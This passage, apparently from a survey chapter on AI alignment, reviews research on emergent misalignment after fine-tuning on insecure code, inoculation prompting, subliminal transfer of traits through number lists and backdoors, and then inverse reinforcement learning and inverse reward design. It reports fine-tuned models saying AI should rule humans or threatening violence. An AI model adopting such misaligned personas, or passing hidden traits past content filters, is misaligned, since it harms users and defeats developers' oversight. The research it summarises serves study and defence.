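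Much of the difference remained after the models had gone through the same chatbot training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with the good examples did so 9% of the time. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining also worked, so a developer could try this without restarting pretraining. The added documents lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

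Counting the alarming stories in each dataset would have led to at least one wrong prediction. After chatbot training, the model given extra stories about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one given ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, but they did not establish this.

These were small models, and the researchers could do only one training run for each main dataset. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting for hours with real tools. The results show that text about AI can affect how a model predicts an AI will behave, but not how much it affects the behavior of a leading model after much longer training.

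### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning datasets are easier to read than pretraining datasets because they are far smaller. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, January 2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should rule over people.

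It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on the 48 questions chosen in advance. GPT-4o did not become misaligned after fine-tuning on secure code. The effect also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, although the assistant's answers were the same.

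Someone who read the 6,000 examples would have seen the security flaws, but would have had little reason to expect a model trained on them to express opinions about ruling humanity. Broad misalignment is even harder to predict from reading some other datasets. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it with examples in which the assistant merely had unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, and the answers with the most upvotes also did, to a lesser degree.

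Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect is far from universal. They reproduced the GPT-4o result, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code in both runs. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

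Those two models were among the largest, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters. Other results also suggest that size matters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four of the large models it covers, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an earlier study of smaller open models found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time. Size may therefore explain most of the failed replications. But a very large untuned base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the effect in only one of two runs, so size is not the whole explanation.

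### Why the effect spreads

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes which kind of author the model imitates. During pretraining, the model learned to write in the voice of many characters, some of them malicious. An assistant that hides security flaws in its code resembles a malicious character, so the fine-tuned model behaves like one on other tasks too.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being careful and 1% to it being malicious. A careful assistant writes insecure code without a warning 5% of the time, and a malicious one does so 90% of the time. After one such example, the probability of malice should rise to 15%, and after two, to 77%. If a teacher had asked for the insecure code, both assistants would provide it, so the example would not be evidence of malice. This comparison explains why the framing of an example can matter more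 than its content, although fine-tuning does not literally do this calculation.

The framing does not always help much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which models fine-tuned on the teaching version were still significantly more misaligned than before the fine-tuning. Its own experiments did not clearly rank the two versions.

Fine-tuning may also damage what a model learned in its safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment tended to lose more of it, though they warn that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Damage would explain why even popular chemistry answers had an effect. It can't be the only cause, since Zhang and colleagues note that the journal version of Betley's paper reported signs of broad misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, and so had no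 safety training to damage. They also consider talk of characters more of a description than a mechanism. Many researchers who have looked for the mechanism inside the network find a shared direction for different kinds of harmful behaviour.

### Stopping early and changing the framing

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by training less. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every five training steps and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs that showed the effect, that copy had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task, and at least 90% in five of the runs.

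Zhang and colleagues report less encouraging results. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. When they varied the learning schedule for a model trained on risky financial advice, every run that was clearly better aligned had also learned less from the examples. The two results are compatible if the loss keeps falling after a model has more or less mastered the task. The success of early stopping also depends on the subject. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it prevented broad misalignment in only 67% of cases on medical data, where the bad advice is closer to the broad misalignment.

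Tan and colleagues' remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the training examples as they are but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. In their toy case, a model trained on correct answers to mathematics questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters, learned to use both. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model still answered in capital letters, but in English, when used without the instruction.

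Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each insecure-code example removed almost all the broader misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. The same sentence also worked for the unpopular tastes. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect on the insecure-code models.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the examples less surprising. With the next-token loss, the push on the correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.8, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.2, so there is less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general.

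The instruction must therefore bring out the trait before training starts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, reports that instructions that bring out the trait more strongly give better protection. But safety-trained models may refuse such instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that many of them failed to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment, and that the best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

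The model may also still be able to show the trait. Some of Tan and colleagues' treated models gave misaligned answers again when they were told "You write insecure code", although their training had not included that sentence. A developer also has to know or guess which trait to name, though the guess can be fairly general. One fine-tuning experiment used an instruction saying that the assistant turns malicious when "an unusual token" appears. This largely disabled a backdoor, although the instruction didn't name the trigger.

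Better pretraining data did not prevent fine-tuning from misaligning the models. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on narrow harmful examples, and all four became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI.

### Traits in unrelated numbers

In all these cases, a reader could see something in the data connected with the result, even if it was only an odd taste in music. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud and colleagues removed that visible connection. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the student, GPT-4.1 nano, named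 the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%.

Misalignment could also pass through numbers this way. The effect generally did not occur when the teacher and student had different base models, which suggests that the numbers do not contain a message about owls that any reader could decode.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is the matrix that says how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

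$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The second expression is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it no further away in that direction. The input can be about owls or about numbers. With different starting weights, the student's $J$ is a different matrix and the argument fails. But the result covers a single small step, and it does not predict how strongly the student will acquire a particular trait.

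Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this strength depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces the compute and memory needed. It keeps the original weights fixed and, for each weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

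In a small Qwen model, the transfer was strongest at a middle rank and weak at lower and higher ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

The student's instructions mattered just as much. Qwen's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", had come before every training example. With that instruction, a rank-32 student trained on a wolf-lover's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 8.9% before training. Without it, the rate was 12.9%. When the researchers switched on the added matrices only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect on cats and eagles remained.

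Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. Their conclusion is well supported for small open models, but it may not explain the original results, which came mainly from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains its models.

Researchers have not settled how the numbers carry the trait. One group traced the transfer to the few places in a list where teachers with different traits would choose different digits, and it stopped when training skipped those places. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) gives another account, in which the teacher's instruction acts like a single direction in its activations and fine-tuning installs that direction in the student. One paper reports that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, a common type of training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, but another found transfer without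 one.

Filtering examples by content cannot remove a trait that isn't visible in them, and Cloud and colleagues had already filtered their lists strictly. Tan and colleagues have early evidence that inoculation prompting can block the transfer, but to use it, a developer would again have to suspect the trait. A simpler precaution is to take machine-written examples from a model with a different base. This requires knowing which model wrote each example, which is often not recorded for text collected from the web.

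## Inferring goals from observed choices

A policy that has only copied a commuter's turns has no basis for choosing another route when roadworks close a street. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the commuter's goal by looking for a reward function that would explain the observed turns, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour from it. A machine that found the right reward function could plan a route around the roadworks, and might do the task better than the person it had observed.

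### Why a reward of zero fits everything

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An observer sees optimal behaviour, knows how the world responds to each action, and has to find the reward function. Ng and Russell had in mind both teaching machines a skill and working out what a natural system is optimising. They considered the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

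Suppose the demonstrator takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for the states, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state. The discount rate $\gamma$, a number below 1, says how much a reward loses in value with each step of delay. Ng and Russell proved that the demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

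$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The last two factors give the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from each state onwards. The first factor compares where $a_1$ leads with where $a$ would have led. The condition therefore requires that no other action would have taken the demonstrator anywhere better.

For example, a person who can go to either the kitchen or the study each hour might always choose the kitchen. The condition then requires only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the study's. Respective rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 1,000 and −5, or 0 and 0. If every state has a reward of zero, the left side of the condition is zero for any behaviour, so this reward function is equally consistent with careful and drunk driving.

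Ng and Russell added two rules of thumb for choosing among the candidate reward functions. The reward function should make the demonstrator's action better than the next best one by as much as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards. It should also keep the rewards small, which leaves most states with zero reward. These rules exclude the all-zero answer, but they reflect the researchers' judgment rather than evidence about the demonstrator.

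### The maximum-entropy method

People make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward function that makes their recorded behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the requirement of optimal behaviour with a model in which people merely choose better paths more often. They developed it to predict the routes of taxi drivers. It works as follows:

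1. Describe each path $\zeta$ by a list of counts, $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Assume that the path's reward is a weighted sum of these counts, $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$, with unknown weights $\theta$.
2. Average the counts over the recorded trips.
3. Consider every way of assigning probabilities to paths that gives the same average counts, and pick the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the probability most evenly.
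4. Find the weights that produce this distribution by starting from a guess and adjusting each weight until the model's average counts match the drivers'.

The third step avoids inventing preferences that the counts don't support. It leads to the formula

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

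Suppose that two routes differ only in their left turns, with none on the first and two on the second. Drivers take the first on 88% of trips, so they average 0.24 left turns per trip. With a weight of zero on left turns, the model predicts an even split and an average of 1 left turn, which is too many, so the weight should fall. At a weight of −1, the model also predicts 88% for the first route, and the adjustment stops. The model can now predict choices on streets where nobody recorded a trip. If two other routes differ only by a single left turn, it predicts that drivers will avoid the turn 73% of the time.

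The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm doesn't list them. It works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the model predicts each road will be used.

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 counts, and their method learned a weight for each count. On 7,403 trips not used for training, the method's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest estimated travel time. The method beat the best rival method for learning rewards by only about one percentage point. A person can also read the 22 weights, and this readability is part of the appeal of newer methods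 that learn a reward function as program code.

The formula is one version of Boltzmann-rational choice. In another common version, the person chooses one action at a time, with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most reward she could still get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The rationality parameter, $\beta$, describes how reliably she picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

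The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same person's preferences. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action model first divides the probability equally between the two opening turns, so the path that branches off alone gets 50% and the others get 25% each. If drivers used all three equally, an observer using the action-by-action model would conclude that they disliked the lone path.

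### Different rewards, same choices

Even a correct model of how people choose leaves several reward functions that no behaviour can tell apart. Multiplying every reward by two changes nothing about which policy is best. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

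A commuter drives over a bridge to the office, and arriving is worth 10 points. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and $\Phi$ set to 5 on the bridge and zero elsewhere, the new reward function gives 5 points for driving onto the bridge and takes away 5 for driving off it. The last move is then worth 5 points instead of 10, but the whole trip still earns her 10. If she turns round on the bridge, she loses the 5 points and ends up with nothing, as she would under the original reward function. No record of her driving could show whether she likes bridges, as the second reward function might suggest.

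In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, by multiplication by a positive number, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. An observer who knows that a person is Boltzmann-rational and has seen enough of her choices can narrow the reward function down this far. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for planning in the same environment. An observer learns less from purely optimal behaviour, because it identifies the best policies but not how the person would rank the others.

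Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data could single out one reward function. Observing a person in many environments can resolve some of the ambiguity. For instance, if she keeps using the bridge after a quicker tunnel opens, she may like the bridge after all. But drawing that inference requires knowing how she turns preferences into choices.

### Tea, coffee and mistakes

Suppose someone can have tea or coffee every morning, and picks tea 73% of the time. If she is Boltzmann-rational, then

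$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R_{\text{tea}} - R_{\text{coffee}})}}$$

which equals 73% when $\beta$ times the reward difference is about 1. Her choices reveal the product of the two numbers but neither of them separately. If the reward is what a drink is really worth to her in pounds, all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea minus value of coffee | $\beta$, per pound | Chance of choosing tea |
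|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for tea, acted on carefully | £0.10 | 10 | 73% |
| Strong preference for tea, acted on carelessly | £10 | 0.1 | 73% |
| Preference for coffee, acted on perversely | −£1 | −1 | 73% |

What a machine should buy her depends on which explanation is right. If tea costs £1 more than coffee one morning, the machine should buy coffee under the first explanation and tea under the second. Under the third, it should buy coffee every day. Watching her for another thousand mornings would make the 73% more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

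Her other purchases might help the observer tell the first two cases apart. If the same $\beta$ governed everything she did, the observer could learn from her choices about money how much a pound matters to her. But people can be more careful with money than with drinks, and the observer would have to infer how careful she was about each from the same sort of evidence.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

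A machine that knew nothing about the planner could therefore do great harm while trying to help. Whatever policy it followed, under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour it would lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Such a program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

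- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces her behaviour.
- She gets a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner in a true explanation also gives another explanation of the same behaviour that is about as simple. For the tea drinker, a preference for tea with $\beta = 1$ becomes a preference for coffee with $\beta = -1$, which adds only two minus signs to the description. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't tell us whether a person wants something or its opposite.

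Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a description of a realistic planner has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change her mind when questions come in a different order. The argument about mirror images doesn't depend on this conjecture, but both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short.

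Despite these results, it may still be possible to know what another person wants. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what is rational and what others are likely to want, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A developer would have to build in similar assumptions. For example, assuming that $\beta$ is positive would rule out the perverse coffee lover. This assumption is reasonable for drinks, but less so for gambling and other situations where people regularly act against their own interests.

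### When data are unlimited

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay hosted by Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that better data and more computing power would not be enough to solve the problem. He imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem, and thinks researchers have made very little progress on it in general.

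Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person would only reproduce her behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than she does, a machine needs a model of her mistakes that specifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. More accurate prediction normally improves a model, but it doesn't separate her mistakes from the rest of her behaviour.

Boltzmann-rational choice is a very simple model that treats mistakes as random slips, which are more likely when the options are close in value. A system that infers goals with this model can therefore correct for mistakes that scatter over many options, much as a vote among chess players can. But if most players fall for the same trap, the system will infer that they wanted to fall for it.

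Christiano thinks that listing the ways people depart from rational behaviour might be as hard as writing a complete model of behaviour. There may not even be a fact about what a perfectly rational version of someone would do. He suspects that the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf. He accepts that simple models of error have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts they will be for decisions such as how to design a city or run a company, where the consequences spread much further and people have no comparable record of nearly rational choices.

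### Wrong models of the chooser

Observers also make more ordinary errors about the person they are watching. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe how an observer can be wrong about which actions a person could have taken, what she knew, or how far ahead she was planning. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. It may likewise infer that someone who keeps forgetting her password enjoys resetting it.

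Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the paper slightly less valuable. They gave her choices to two models. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the model inferred that all her choices had been very noisy, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started.

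The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives so much extra weight to the present that she keeps putting off work she means to do. This model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Both models were given the same choices, so the difference in their results came entirely from their assumptions about her.

A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still be wrong about what she wants. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on the hundredth, a model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her actual goal should do better, but only by one percentage point, and a small error elsewhere in it could lower its accuracy by more than that. Training for predictive accuracy might then select the first model.

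One objection is that the details of her work would reveal her goal, since she would presumably do boring work differently if she did it for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans grant that this is reasonable, but note that language models based on simple word sequences used to predict text better than models based on grammatical structure, so a model can have the right sort of structure and still predict worse. They add that much of the available data consists of short records of many people, or covers only what someone does online, where a website may record what a student read but not the exam she was reading for.

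### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a completely wrong one. Two groups of researchers have reached conclusions about this that seem to conflict.

The pessimistic results come from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite, and most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, or about how the world responds to actions, the distance between the inferred reward function and the person's actual one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

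The commuter's bridge shows how such a small error can have a large effect. Suppose she discounts at 0.98 a step while the observer assumes 0.99. Potential shaping at 0.99 doesn't change the behaviour that the observer's model predicts, so the observer may end up with a reward function in which $\Phi$ is 1,000 on the bridge. At the true rate of 0.98, the added terms no longer cancel, and each step on the bridge earns a bonus of $(0.99 - 0.98) \times 1{,}000 = 10$ points, as much as the office is worth. A machine that planned with this reward function might keep going back to the bridge. A smaller error in the discount rate would have the same effect if $\Phi$ were larger.

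A wrong value of $\beta$ does no such damage if one positive $\beta$ governs all of a person's choices, because changing it multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies the same. But small errors in the record of behaviour can be serious. Two people who pick tea 50.1% and 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but the model gives them opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function can rule out errors of this kind. Their measure of error does not depend on how large the rewards are, so the tea example is a complete reversal by that measure even if the person hardly cares which drink she gets.

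Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too found a bad worst case. For tasks with continuous actions and any set of recordings, they constructed a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. The construction is highly artificial because it changes the person's behaviour only at the actions the observer happened to record.

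Their main result is that such errors stay within limits under two conditions. Let $\theta^*$ be the true numbers in the reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the observer's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward function.

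The first condition is that only one reward function fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, with the constant $c$ measuring its strength. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla ice cream should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

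They tested the result in three small grid worlds, where the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip, and in the game Lunar Lander. In one test, they trained a network to imitate ten people they had recorded playing the game, and treated this network as the true human. As they moved the observer's model of the human from near-perfect play towards the network, the error in the inferred reward function fell. They saw no case where a small error in the model caused a disastrous error in the reward function.

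The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and measure different things:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions that fit the data | Exactly one fits best | Many can fit equally well |
| Size of an error | Squared difference between the numbers in the reward functions | Difference in how they rank policies |
| Cases covered by the guarantee | Average over possible recordings | Every possible reward function |
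| Extra condition on behaviour | Strong log-concavity | None of this kind |

The most important assumption Hong and colleagues make is that there is a single best reward function. This excludes the situation that produces the spurious bonus for the bridge, in which many reward functions fit the commuter's driving equally well. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. There was also little ambiguity in their experiments, because the observer knew the form of the reward function and had to find one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

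The choice of measure matters too. If tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee and the observer infers that it is worth 0.01 less, the squared error is only 0.0004, but a machine that acted on the estimate would always choose the wrong drink. A correct bound can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound $D$ by a formula proportional to the error in the discount rate. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula gives 400, while a model that guessed among the four actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.39.

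On the other hand, Skalse and Abate count a model as unreliable if it fails for a single pair of reward functions, however unlikely that pair is. A learner designed to favor small rewards, as Ng and Russell's is, would probably not assign 1,000 points to a bridge. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still included. A designer who knows what a task is about and needs only one or two numbers can often set such limits. That designer has good reason to trust the hopeful result, but nobody knows how to set the limits for everything a person values.

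### Choice and welfare

Economists tried to infer what people want from their choices long before computer scientists did. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, a person who buys one thing when she could have had another shows that she prefers the one she bought. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that work on eliciting preferences usually deals with single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of them. Both need an assumption that links choice to preference. Armstrong and Mindermann think the economists' assumption is often acceptable but can be too strong, since a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

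The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Rational Fools* (1977). People sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for them because they have made a promise or feel a duty, which Sen called commitment. If someone gives up a well-paid job on principle, she hasn't made a mistake, but an observer would be wrong to infer from her choice that she is better off without the job.

Sen also argued that the list of options can affect a choice. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a guest who would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the extra option. Boltzmann-rational choice can't represent this if the reward for tea stays the same, because the odds between two options depend only on their own rewards. If the guest is nine times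 as likely to stay for tea as to leave, that ratio must still be nine after cocaine is added.

The model can accommodate the guest's choices by treating tea with a host who offers cocaine as a different option from tea with a host who doesn't. But if the observer may redescribe the options after every surprising choice, any behaviour counts as consistent, and the choices no longer narrow down what the person might want. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which differences between situations matter.

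Online platforms face these problems on a large scale. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how much they use it. Part of each user acts on impulse, and part considers what is worthwhile. Users can therefore spend a long time on the platform and get very little out of it. A series of changes can also raise their use steadily until they suddenly quit. The platform can fail its users despite its good intentions because it mistakes use for benefit.

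A platform may increase use by offering more useful articles, which may also improve users' welfare, or more tempting ones, which may reduce it. A model that treats mistakes as random noise can't distinguish these cases, and a thousand regretted clicks would only strengthen its inference that the user wanted to click. The platform could give more weight to calmer decisions, such as deleting an app, or ask users to compare two versions of their feed. This also requires an assumption about people, that these choices reflect what they want better than clicks do. The assumption is plausible, but it can't be established from the clicks.

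*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, questions whether preferences are the right target for alignment. The paper argues that a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. A person torn between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have no underlying scale that ranks one above the other. A theory of rational choice also doesn't determine which preferences a machine should serve, since someone can pursue a cruel aim consistently. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

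One possible reply is that preferences still shape the negotiation, because people will accept or reject a standard according to what they want. This is only partly convincing, because people can agree on a rule for different reasons and without comparing everything they value on one scale, so a negotiation requires less of them than a complete reward function would. Another reply is that a reward function can include duties and prohibitions as well as personal tastes, so the difficulty may lie in overly simple reward functions and not in the general approach. This keeps the mathematics but gives up the claim that choices alone can reveal the reward function, since a person who obeys a rule may believe in it or may fear being caught.

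Even with excellent role-based standards, an assistant would still have to infer some goals from behaviour, such as whether its user wants tea this morning. But it would have to infer much less, and the standards could specify when to ask the user instead of guessing.

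## Inverse reward design

A designer can write a reward function herself instead of leaving a machine to infer one from behaviour, but she then has to anticipate every situation in which the machine will use it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer whose robot has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She trains software to recognise the terrain, then writes a reward function that favours short routes and avoids grass where possible. She doesn't think of lava. If the robot later encounters lava, the software's classification is meaningless, so the reward function gives the lava an arbitrary value and the robot may drive into it.

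A designer's reward function is a proxy for the one she intended. The two lead to similar behaviour in the environments she had in mind, but may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the proxy as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the environments she wrote it for. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the intended reward function from the proxy and those environments.

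People interpret language in a similar way. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. This conclusion depends on what else the speaker could have said, just as the inference in inverse reward design depends on which other reward functions the designer could have written.

Unlike a demonstrator, the designer doesn't have to be able to do the task herself. She can adjust the numbers until the robot's behaviour looks right.

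### From the proxy to the intention

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the reward to be a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a route such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let $w$ be a candidate for the weights the designer intended and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote. In the training environment $\tilde M$, a robot that follows the proxy produces average feature counts $\tilde\phi$, so its behaviour is worth $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ to her if $w$ is what she intended. The observation model is

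$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \sum_{v} e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi_v}$$

where $v$ runs over all the proxies she could have written and $\tilde\phi_v$ are the counts each would produce. If the possible weights are continuous, an integral replaces the sum. This is Boltzmann-rational choice again, with reward functions as the options. The parameter $\beta$ now describes how good she is at choosing a proxy that works in training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

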